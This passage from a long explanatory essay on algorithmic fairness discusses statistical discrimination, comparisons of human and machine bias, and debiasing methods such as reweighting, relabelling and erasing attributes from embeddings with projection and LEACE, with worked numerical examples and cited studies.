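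People do not generally treat accuracy as a moral defence either. A restaurant owner with racist customers may be right that hiring a Black waiter would lose him business, but refusing to hire one still seems discriminatory. Neri's lecture notes describe using group averages this way as illegal in hiring and lending but legal in insurance.

Kenneth Arrow's 1973 model shows how employers can make a belief about a group true by acting on it. Suppose training costs any worker 10 and a good job is worth 40. Employers expect workers from group B to be untrained, so they give good jobs to half of the trained workers from group A but only a fifth of those from group B. Training is then worth 20 to workers in group A, who take it, and 8 to workers in group B, who remain untrained, as employers expected. *Will Affirmative Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes* explains that this can happen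 even when the groups start out identical.

A model trained on these workers' records would correctly predict that people in group B lack training, and it would pass any test on held-out data. But the data would not show that group B would train if employers treated it like group A. Efficiency and justice conflict here only in the short run. Each employer gains by using the stereotype, but every worker in group B who skips training because of it misses a net gain of 10 that equal treatment would have offered.

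Phelps's case is harder because the difference in averages may have causes that no single employer can affect. A decision-maker should still check that the difference exists. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) covers newer models in which people hold mistaken beliefs about groups. An employer who believes that group B averages 50 when it averages 60 imposes the same four-point penalty, which makes the employer's predictions worse.

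### Whether ethical harm is only a larger cost

A welfarist, who thinks that only well-being matters morally, can accept much of this and still deny that bias against people differs in kind from bias against russets. On this view, the sorter's owner can consider only the price of apples because apples feel nothing. For people, designers would have to count distress, lost trust, poorer health and the group's lasting disadvantage. Once they weight each of these properly, they can minimise the total as they would for apples. The city of Amsterdam moved towards this approach when it decided to count the burden on people it wrongly investigated.

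The woman whose sexist employer accidentally did her a favour was not harmed, so her case is a counterexample to the view that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. Welfarists have two main answers. One is that the employer has a bad character but did nothing wrong. The other is to defend a general rule against discrimination, because people who judge case by case whether their discrimination is harmless will often get it wrong. Such a rule suits software, since a developer cannot foresee every case in which a biased model will do harm. But it bases the wrong done to the woman on what usually happens to other people, and she seems to have a complaint of her own.

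Adding up gains and losses can also justify almost anything if enough people gain. Suppose the benefits software saves each of the 900 people outside the ethnic group £60 in taxes, and each of the 50 wrongly refused people loses £1,000. The gains come to £54,000 and the losses to £50,000, so a simple total favours the software. Counting the victims' losses double reverses the result, but raising the tax saving to £120 each would reverse it again. Someone who believes that people have a right not to suffer discrimination will deny that any number of small tax savings could make up for it. Welfarists reply that unlimited rights have absurd results too, since a city cannot spend its whole budget on preventing one wrongful refusal.

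The main question is therefore whether fairness to a group can be traded against other gains or limits how those gains may be pursued. An engineer could treat fairness as a trade-off by giving it extra weight in the loss, or as a limit by setting a maximum error rate that no saving elsewhere can override. The same question arises with compensation. Back payments with interest can restore the money a wrongly refused claimant lost, but if the refusal was also demeaning, the city may owe an apology and a change in its practice as well.

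### Comparing the machine with the people it replaces

A biased program may still be fairer than the officials or recruiters who would otherwise decide. Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, calls the question of which is more biased a red herring, because AI reflects the society that produced it. That is a good reason not to treat a program's bias as separate from society's. But an employer choosing between a program and a panel of recruiters still needs to know which will treat applicants better, and a program can reduce a bias as well as copy it.

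How a program's bias compares with that of human decision-makers depends partly on whether one counts decisions or people. Suppose loan officers at five banks each wrongly refuse 40% of sound borrowers from some group, independently of one another. If all five banks instead used a program that wrongly refused 20%, it would refuse the same people at every bank. The program is half as biased per decision. But a sound borrower from the group who tries all five banks has a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of being refused by every loan officer, compared with 20% if the banks use the program. Real loan officers share some prejudices, so their decisions would not be fully independent and the gap would be smaller.

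Published figures for people and machines are hard to compare. In the experiment with 108 companies, applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back, and the researchers estimated that 7% of the jobs involved discrimination against them. Bommasani and colleagues found that the software made unequal recommendations against Black applicants in 10.6% of jobs. These figures don't show that the software is worse than the recruiters, because the experiment compared equally qualified fictional people, while the software assessed real people who may have differed in other ways.

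A decisive comparison would give people and the program the same cases and judge their decisions against an outcome that neither produced, such as whether borrowers later repaid. Those borrowers would have to include some whom both would have refused. The comparison would need to report the errors affecting each group, how serious they were, and how often the same person suffered them repeatedly. It should also test people working with the program, since they may copy its biases.

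Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend on a single algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, could put 939 people through hundreds of hypothetical hiring decisions, which nobody could ask human recruiters to make. This helps only if the algorithm's owners both allow outsiders to test it and act on the results.

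## Hiding attributes, rebalancing data and correcting labels

Most of the biases described so far begin in the training data, so developers often try to repair the data before they train a model. They can delete the protected attribute, change how much each example counts, or replace the labels.

### Hiding the attribute

Deleting race or sex from the inputs is intuitive, and Gradient Institute's *Ignorance isn’t bliss* describes it as a common practice. Researchers call it fairness through unawareness. Its main weakness is that the other inputs can reveal the missing attribute.

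Suppose a company's recruiters used to mark applicants out of 100 and took ten points off every woman's mark. A model that receives each applicant's gender will learn the penalty. If the developers delete gender, the model may still receive proxies, which are permitted inputs that carry information about it. The formula with the smallest average squared error is then

predicted mark = merit − 10 × probability that the applicant is a woman, given the proxies

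A single weak proxy does little harm. Say that half of the applicants are women, and that 60% of the women and 40% of the men mention a certain hobby. An applicant who mentions it has a 60% chance of being a woman and loses six points, while one who doesn't loses four. Women then lose 5.2 points on average and men 4.8, so the gap falls from ten points to 0.4. But the gap returns as the model receives more hobbies of the same kind:

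| Number of proxies | How often they identify gender correctly | Gap between equally good men and women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.4 points |
| 5 | 68% | 1.7 points |
| 25 | 85% | 5.6 points |
| 101 | 98% | 9.4 points |

These figures assume that the hobbies are unrelated to each other among people of the same gender. Real proxies overlap, so a model would need more of them, but many models receive thousands of inputs. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of browsing histories in the textbook chapter *Classification*. A visit to Pinterest is weak evidence of gender, because visiting was only slightly more common among American women than men, but a whole browsing history contains many such clues. They argue that deleting the attribute and retraining a model with this many inputs produces an essentially equivalent classifier.

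Developers could delete the proxies too, but that might leave little data. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) discusses a model that advises judges on parole. A prisoner's previous offences are relevant, but the record may also reflect biased policing, so the developers must either discard useful data or keep data that may be biased. Kusner and Loftus suggest mapping what causes what. In their example, a visa applicant's country of origin influences both the person's religion and the decision, while type of work has no link to religion. An algorithm that used only type of work would therefore give the same answer whatever the applicant's religion. But several causal maps can fit the same data, so choosing one takes experiments and expert knowledge.

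Deleting a protected attribute can hurt the people it is meant to protect. When Gradient Institute removed gender from an example hiring model and left only experience, accuracy fell from 77% to 74% and the share of women among those selected shrank. This could happen if career breaks meant that a woman with eight years' experience was as capable as a man with ten. A model that receives only years of experience will rank her below him, because it needs gender to allow for the difference. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) notes a related criticism, that deletion may make predictions less accurate for every group.

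Hiding an attribute is most useful when a model has few inputs and none is a strong proxy for it, as in the first row of the table.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) reported on the project in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five anonymous people who knew about it. The team, based in Edinburgh, grew to about a dozen people and built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models looked for some 50,000 terms in past applicants' résumés, which covered ten years and came mostly from men.

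By 2015 Amazon had realised that the software treated men and women differently when rating applicants for technical jobs. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but the software also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Editing a few terms gives little assurance that the bias is gone, because many other terms can still indicate gender. If developers removed two of the 101 hobbies in the example above, the other 99 would still identify gender about 98% of the time.

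Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because the software was biased, but also because it recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and its results seemed almost random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin gave no figures for the bias before or after the edits, so it is unclear from this case how much of the penalty survived through proxies. Amazon later formed a new team to try again, with a focus on diversity.

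### Rebalancing groups

Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others, which deleting an input does not do. The city of Amsterdam reweighted the training data for its welfare model. In the earlier example, where a scorer gave everyone the same number, 95% of the examples came from group A and 5% from group B. Counting each example from B ten times and each from A about half a time has the same effect as collecting equal numbers from both groups. The scorer then gives everyone 0.5, halfway between the groups' true values, so it is wrong about everyone by the same amount.

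A scorer that can learn a separate number for each group would be right about everyone under either the original or the new weights, because an error of zero stays zero whatever its weight. Reweighting therefore has the most effect when a model is too simple to fit both groups, and may change little in a large network that can fit almost every training example. The scorer can remove the error only if it can tell the groups apart, so hiding the attribute prevents it from doing so unless there are good proxies for the group.

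Reweighting also cannot supply missing information. If 50 of 1,000 examples come from group B, counting each of them ten times does not provide the variety of 500 different people. If the weights are instead set so that both groups have equal total weight, and scatter is equal in both groups, a weighted average of all 1,000 examples is as noisy as a plain average of 190.

### Beauty scorers trained on two groups and on six

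Collecting pictures of more groups would avoid that problem, but it does not ensure equal scores. In *Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors*, Hamel and Busch (2025) trained two models to score beauty, both from the same kind of image network. They trained one on 5,500 photographs of Asian and white people, and the other on 2,550 photographs of people from six ethnic groups, with each photograph in the second set rated by about 300 people of varied backgrounds. They expected the six-group model to be fairer.

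They ran both on 86,744 photographs from FairFace, a collection designed to represent seven groups evenly, and left out 2,015 in which their software found no face. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Group in FairFace | Two-group scorer | Six-group scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.460 | 0.525 |
| East Asian | 0.470 | 0.563 |
| Hispanic | 0.479 | 0.548 |
| Indian | 0.493 | 0.550 |
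| Middle Eastern | 0.500 | 0.555 |
| Southeast Asian | 0.455 | 0.547 |
| White | 0.479 | 0.556 |

Of the 21 pairs among the seven groups, the two-group scorer gave statistically indistinguishable scores to only one, and the six-group scorer to only two. With the six-group scorer, the range of average scores narrowed slightly, from 0.045 to 0.038, but Black faces replaced Southeast Asian faces as the lowest-scoring group. The gap between white and Black faces grew from 0.019 to 0.031, even though only the six-group scorer had trained on Black faces. This may be because adding photographs of a group also adds raters' opinions of that group. But the datasets also differed in size, raters and marking scale, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of adding groups.

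The number of unequal pairs also makes the differences sound larger than they are. With about 12,000 photographs per group and a standard deviation of 0.1 within each, a gap of only 0.0025 would be statistically significant. Hamel and Busch's test statistics imply that a face's group accounts for about 2% of the variation in how each scorer ranked the photographs. But small gaps can matter when only the highest-scoring faces win. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, a cut-off that admits 1% of East Asian faces under the six-group scorer would admit only about 0.3% of Black faces.

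Whether the gaps are errors is also debatable. Hamel and Busch think a fair scorer should give every group the same distribution of scores, because even slight disparities can do outsized harm to marginalised people. But FairFace has no beauty ratings to check the scores against, and its pictures of different groups may differ in age, lighting or expression. Comparing scores with raters' marks can give a different result. When Hamel and Busch tested the two-group scorer on the six-group photographs, Asian and Black faces had the same low average score of 0.56, but this was 0.02 lower than the raters' marks for Asian faces and 0.04 higher for Black faces.

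### Rebalancing words

Each photograph in these datasets belongs to one ethnic group, but a sentence contains many words, any of which may be linked to a label. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tried to balance thousands of words at once. One of their datasets has about 549,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A single word should not determine the label, but 2,368 of the 2,381 training pairs that contain "nobody" are contradictions, so a model can use the word as a shortcut.

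Serrano and colleagues calculated weights that would bring the labels for each of 3,866 words as close as possible to equal shares. To balance "nobody" alone, each of the 13 exceptions would have to count, on average, 364 times as much as one of the contradictions. In three of the four datasets, the weights made single words more balanced but two-word phrases less balanced. The figures below are average distances from balanced shares, so lower is better.

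| Dataset | Single words, before and after | Two-word phrases, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 |
| Questions and possible answers (QNLI) | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 |
| Possible duplicate questions (QQP) | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 |

A small example illustrates how this can happen. Suppose a dataset has these sentences, labelled yes or no:

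| Sentences that contain | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" but not "park" | 30 | 10 |
| "park" but not "dog" | 30 | 10 |
| both words | 10 | 10 |

Suppose two words each occur in 40 "yes" sentences and 20 "no" sentences, and ten sentences of each kind contain both words. If a programmer triples the weight of the ten "no" sentences with both words, each word is balanced at 40 and 40, but the combination now counts 10 for "yes" and 30 for "no". The programmer could avoid this by giving the extra weight to "no" sentences that contain only one of the words. But 3,866 words can form nearly 15 million two-word phrases. Most never occur, yet even if the programmer balanced all those that do, longer phrases could still be unbalanced.

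Serrano and colleagues then trained models on the reweighted data and compared their accuracy on test examples that fitted the usual pattern and on exceptions. For pretrained models on two of the three datasets, the difference was still very unlikely to be due to chance, although the evidence of bias was weaker than before. Smaller models without pretraining were biased on all three, so pretraining cannot be the only cause. The models may have learned the bias from word pairs. Serrano and colleagues also suggest that exceptions such as the 13 "nobody" pairs are too few and too similar for models to learn a general rule from them, and that some are of poor quality.

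They conclude that rebalancing existing data may not be enough to remove bias from language models. Their experiments used short English texts and one method of choosing weights. They did not try adding new examples, but they cite a study in which doing so made other unwanted correlations worse.

### Methods that look for the bias themselves

Developers often do not know which words or features to balance. Some methods therefore train a helper model to pick up easy shortcuts, then give more weight to the examples it gets wrong. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, analyse a common formula:

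weight = helper's loss / (helper's loss + main model's loss)

If the main model's loss on an example is 0.9, the example gets a weight of 0.69 when the helper's loss is 2, but only 0.1 when the helper's loss is 0.1.

Researchers usually test such methods on artificial data in which almost every example fits the shortcut. In one benchmark, each handwritten digit nearly always appears in its own colour, and a method called LfF raised accuracy on the exceptions from 48.5% to 65.6%. Kuang and colleagues found that biases in real data tend to be weaker and affect fewer examples. By one of their measures, biased features appeared in 8% of examples in a dataset of everyday photographs and 15% in one of criminal risk scores, compared with 100% in the artificial benchmarks.

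With a milder and rarer colour bias, LfF lowered accuracy on the exceptions from 91.1% under ordinary training to 68.4%. Most of the digits no longer had a telltale colour, so the helper learned their shapes, and the formula gave these useful examples little weight. Kuang and colleagues scrambled the helper's pictures so that it could learn colours but not shapes, which brought accuracy back to 91.0%.

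Results on less artificial datasets were mixed. On celebrity photographs, a similar method called JTT raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 45.6% to 73.1%, but reduced average accuracy from 95.8% to 80.5%. Group DRO, which uses group labels to reduce the worst-served group's loss instead of the average loss, reached 91.5% for that group and 92.0% on average. It requires the labels only during training, so an organisation can keep a protected attribute for training and audits without using it in decisions. If the organisation deletes the attribute altogether, it can no longer use this method.

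### Correcting the labels

Group labels would not have fixed the American hospital algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. Hospitals used its scores to choose patients for a programme that gives extra help to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

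The developers had excluded race from the inputs. But the label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year, and Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of illnesses. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to poorer relations between Black patients and the health system. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so predicting the same label more accurately would not have solved the problem. A model that also used race might have predicted Black patients' lower costs even better and given them lower scores.

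The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, without race but with different labels, and examined the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
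| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to illness nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The selected patients then accounted for less of the hospital's spending but more of its patients' illness, so the better label depends partly on what the programme is for.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. A new label that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training method. Doctors' judgement had corrected much less of the bias. At the hospital, 19.2% of the patients in the programme were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had chosen those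 with the most predicted illness at each score.

Finding such a fault requires asking whether the label measures the right thing. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional check, because it reliably measures how much care people use. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a tool that can help compare possible labels, and tests it on this case with a racially balanced sample of only 1,024 patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the same case and finds that the choice of inputs also matters when a label is biased. For example, living far from a hospital might predict low costs because it keeps people from getting care, so including distance could lower the scores of people with unmet needs.

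### Relabelling tweets

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared new labels directly with other repairs. Software that detects toxic tweets often flags harmless ones in African American English, and biased labels in its training data are one cause. Zhou and colleagues took 8,260 tweets in this dialect with a "toxic" label and used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite them in mainstream English. If a classifier rated the new version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to "non-toxic", as they did for 954 tweets, or 12%.

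They also tried several methods that kept the old labels but altered the training procedure or selected a third of the examples. The table includes the two most successful selections, DataMaps-Hard and AFLite.

| Training data | False positive rate for tweets in African American English | Gap between the shares of Black and white authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
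| DataMaps-Hard selection | 13.7% | 5.3 points |
| AFLite selection | 16.8% | 4.3 points |
| Relabelled | 12.7% | 3.7 points |

Relabelling did best on both measures, but it removed only about a third of the gap between Black and white authors. It was also rough. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% of them on average. The test tweets' labels contained similar biases, so the false positive rates are not fully reliable. The gap does not depend on those labels, but treating it as a measure of bias assumes that Black and white authors are equally likely to write toxic tweets.

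Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3 this way in practice, partly because its training data probably contained little African American English. They recommend asking speakers of the dialect to label the tweets. Pointing out the dialect to labellers may also help, since labellers in an earlier study called fewer of these tweets toxic when researchers did so.

### Why new labels work, and when no correct label exists

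As long as the labels contain a penalty, a model can lower its loss by reproducing it. Hiding an attribute makes the penalty harder to reproduce, and reweighting changes which examples matter most, but reproducing the penalty can still lower the loss. Correcting the labels removes that advantage. In the recruitment example, the model subtracted ten points multiplied by the probability that an applicant was a woman. If new marks remove the ten-point penalty, subtracting those points no longer lowers the loss, whether the model receives one proxy or 101.

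Correcting labels requires a better source for them. Obermeyer and colleagues had diagnoses and laboratory tests, although diagnoses can also understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor. Sometimes nobody has recorded the correct answer. Police records contain only the crimes that police learn about, and an employer does not find out how well rejected applicants would have worked. Better labels in such cases may require a survey or a trial period, and some will remain estimates.

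Beauty ratings are harder to correct because there may be no correct answer. Danner, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Ethically Aligned Deep Learning*, report that German students rated European women's faces higher, while Chinese students rated Asian faces higher. Suppose each group of raters adds half a point to the faces it favours. If 80% of the raters are German, European faces gain 0.4 points on average and Asian faces 0.1, a gap of 0.3. With equal numbers of German and Chinese raters the gap disappears, but someone has to decide that the two groups should count equally.

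Danner and colleagues, who cite Beauty.AI as a warning, describe training a "non-biased" network by bringing the average scores of different ethnic groups together at each age. They do not report those averages for the finished network. They also define fairness as equal averages, a contestable standard that Hamel and Busch use too.

Beauty.AI's makers could have corrected some of their labels by having dermatologists count the wrinkles on dark-skinned faces, then using those counts to train and test RYNKL. But no measurement could establish that the person with the fewest wrinkles should win. The organisers would have had to say whose taste the jury was meant to predict and collect ratings from those people.

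## Erasing an attribute from inside the model

Many developers start from a pretrained model whose training data they cannot change, but they can still edit the representations inside it. An attribute such as gender often varies along a direction, a line in the space of representations with "she" towards one end and "he" towards the other. If developers remove every difference along that line, anything that later uses the representations cannot rely on those differences.

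### Projection

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, applied this idea to an embedding which represents each word as 300 numbers and was trained on Google News articles. To find the gender direction, they took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. They calculated the single direction that best accounted for the ten differences. A single pair would be less reliable because words have several uses; "man", for example, can also be an exclamation or a verb.

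Call this direction g and give it a length of 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues replaced the vector w of each gender-neutral word with its projection:

w − (w · g) g

The dot product w · g, the sum of the products of the matching numbers, measures how far w extends along g. Subtracting that much of g leaves a vector that does not extend along g. They then rescaled the result to length 1. They skipped this subtraction for words such as "queen" and "brother", which refer to gender by definition.

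Suppose each word has only three numbers and g is (1, 0, 0). The first number is then positive for words that lean towards "she" and negative for words that lean towards "he". The second is high for words that appear near mentions of people and low for words that appear near mentions of machines. The third has nothing to do with gender.

| Word | Original vector | After projection and rescaling |
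|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| engineer | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| mechanic | (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.8, 0.6) |

For "nurse", w · g is 0.6, so the projection subtracts (0.6, 0, 0) and leaves (0, 0.8, 0), which becomes (0, 1, 0) after rescaling. "Nurse" is now equally similar to "she" and "he". But its similarity to "receptionist" has only changed from 0.87 to 0.80, and its similarity to "mechanic" from −0.87 to −0.80. A program that checks whether the second number is positive can still sort all four words by the gender they were originally associated with.

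Bolukbasi and colleagues called this problem indirect bias. In their embedding, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to gender. They calculated this by comparing the similarity before and after removing the gender direction g, so the figure leaves out any gender association that lies along other directions.

### What remained in the "debiased" words

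In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured how much gender information remained after debiasing. They tested the projected embedding and one from a 2018 method, trained to put gender into the last number of each vector so that users can drop that number. They excluded words that are gendered by definition and labeled the rest male or female according to which way they had originally leaned.

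In the first test, they took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly toward each gender and had an algorithm divide them into two clusters using only the distances between them. In the second, they trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most strongly leaning words and tested it on the other 4,000. Guessing would be right about half the time in both tests. They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had leaned male, and compared that count with the word's original lean.

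| Test | Projection, before and after | Dropping the last number, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the cluster that matches their original lean | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier's accuracy on new words | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |
| Correlation between a word's lean and its neighbours' | 0.74 → 0.69 | 0.77 → 0.74 |

Gonen and Goldberg concluded that both methods mostly hide the bias. They worried more about programs that learn from such embeddings than about the distance between "nurse" and "she". A résumé classifier trained on biased hiring records could learn to penalise some words that lean female, and then penalise their neighbours in the embedding too, without using the gender direction.

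They did not test a résumé classifier, however, and the words they chose were the easiest to sort. Some of what they recovered may be ordinary meaning. As Bolukbasi and colleagues pointed out, "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but any useful embedding would place them close together. An embedding that passed all of these tests might have lost some of the words' meanings along with the stereotypes.

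### Removing more directions

If removing one direction is not enough, developers can remove others. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Such a classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. They removed the direction the classifier used, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated the process.

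In the three-number example, the second classifier would use the second number. Removing it would leave "nurse" and "engineer" both at (0, 0, 0), erasing their difference in meaning along with gender. An embedding with 300 numbers can lose gender information and still keep differences in meaning. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy on the most strongly leaning words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, no better than guessing. Word vectors still had sensible neighbours, and on one standard test their similarities matched human judgements better than before.

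Letting classifiers find the directions worked much better than choosing them by hand. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten learned directions, a linear classifier predicted gender correctly 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% after they removed ten directions defined by pairs such as "she" and "he". But a small neural network could still predict gender correctly 85.0% of the time after all 35 rounds of removal. A different non-linear classifier, of the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance, so a failed attempt to recover an attribute is weak evidence that it has gone. For names of professions, the correlation between a word's gender lean and its neighbours' original lean fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

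Another approach trains the embedding against a second network that tries to predict gender from it, penalising the embedding when the prediction succeeds. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, found that clustering then matched the original gender lean for 66% of words, compared with 88.9% after projection. The embedding had only 1,312 words, all from a single book, so the advantage may not hold for a full vocabulary.

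Repeated projection may also be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the difference between the average male and average female vectors, protects against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds. The single projection disturbs the other words' neighbours less.

### A guarantee against linear classifiers

*LEACE* (2023) shows why the difference between averages matters so much. It proves that no linear classifier can predict an attribute better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average representation. This holds for all convex losses, including the usual ones.

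One half of the proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average representation, so groups with the same average representation get the same average score. Any variation in scores around that average is uncorrelated with the attribute, and with a convex loss it can only add error. If the average representations differ, a classifier can lower its loss by giving a little weight to the direction in which they differ.

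LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, is also the name of the method that makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible. For two groups, it replaces each representation x with

x − k d, where k = [d · S⁻¹(x − m)] / [d · S⁻¹d]

Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages, m is the overall average, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.

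Suppose each representation has two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and the groups' averages differ by 1 in both. Ordinary projection along that difference would change the representations by an average squared distance of 50.5. LEACE would change them by only about 2, because it sets how far to move each representation along the difference almost entirely from the second number. This leaves alone the large, mostly irrelevant variation in the first number.

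The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose one of the model's internal numbers is 0 for every woman, −1 for half of the men and 1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier gains nothing from this number. But its square is 0 for every woman and 1 for every man, and a neural network can easily learn to compute something similar.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much non-linear information survives in practice. They used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from four image models' encodings of face photographs. On new photographs, a linear classifier ranked a random face with the attribute above a random face without it about 54% to 55% of the time, and a small neural network did so 86% to 90% of the time. Chance is 50%. The linear classifier scored slightly above chance because LEACE's guarantee is exact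 only for the data used to calculate the edit.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) uses neural networks instead of linear classifiers in a version of repeated projection, to reach information that the linear ones miss. But *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can stop every non-linear classifier without damaging the representations, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. The linear guarantee is most useful when the next step is also linear, like the last layer of many classifiers.

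### Equal averages overall and unequal treatment within a job

Even a linear classifier can treat men and women differently after gender has been successfully erased. The LEACE paper tested its method on short biographies, from which a linear classifier had to predict each person's profession. It measured bias as the difference between the shares of women and men in a profession whom the classifier identified correctly, summarised over all professions. Erasing gender reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the classifier on the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

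This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns women and men as a whole and not, for example, female and male nurses. Suppose a score is 1 for every nurse and 0 for every surgeon, and that 80% of the women in the data are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons. The average score is then 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. The score treats every nurse alike, but it reveals something about gender because the two professions have different shares of women. An edit that makes the averages equal by shifting each gender's scores would produce these results:

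| Person | Original score | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 0.7 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 1.3 |
| Female surgeon | 0 | −0.3 |
| Male surgeon | 0 | 0.3 |

Both genders now average 0.5. But men score 0.6 higher than women in the same profession, a difference that did not exist before the edit.

He and colleagues proved that the conflict is general. If an attribute is correlated with what a model has to predict, no edit can make the averages equal both overall and within each category while leaving a useful linear signal for the task. Developers therefore have to choose between overall equality and equality within categories. Ravfogel and colleagues had already moved towards equality within categories in their test on biographies, where they trained each round's classifier on people from a single profession. For one type of representation, this roughly halved the gap, from 0.184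 to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

### Whether biased representations lead to biased decisions

The work on embeddings assumed that a less biased representation would produce fairer decisions. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made embeddings both less and more biased, either by rebalancing the training text or by moving the finished vectors, then trained hundreds of models on them in English and Spanish.

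The two tasks were detecting hate speech and working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", for example, a biased system may link "she" to the nurse. For each model, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the embedding's score on the word association test with the gap in the model's performance between groups. The score and the gap were moderately correlated in a few conditions. In most conditions, they were uncorrelated, or models with less biased embeddings had larger gaps.

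The three-number example suggests how this can happen. If a program relies only on the second number, changing the first will alter the association score but none of the program's decisions.

Part of the mismatch came from the choice of test words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the analysis with an association test built from the same words as the tasks. It finds moderate to high correlations for pronouns, but little or none for hate speech. Even for pronouns, an embedding with an association score of zero produced a performance gap of around 0.1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) describes the reverse case, in which a strong correlation between a measure and biased decisions disappeared when the researchers calculated the measure on a different dataset. The title of *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision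 Leakage* (2026) states a similar conclusion for language models.

A better warning sign may be how easily a classifier can learn gender from a model's representations. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov trained models to predict professions from biographies. In an ordinary model, the performance gap between men and women in each profession had a correlation of 0.76 with the share of women in it. Training on equal numbers of men and women from each profession reduced this to 0.32. But gender remained almost as easy to extract as before, and when the researchers retrained only the model's last layer, the correlation rose back to 0.70.

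Low extractability does not guarantee fair decisions either. Removing names and words such as "he" and "she" from the training biographies made gender much harder to extract, but the correlation was still 0.70. Someone who wants fairer decisions therefore has to test the decisions directly. Measuring extractability is also useful when other people may later retrain the model.

### Editing a language model as it reads résumés

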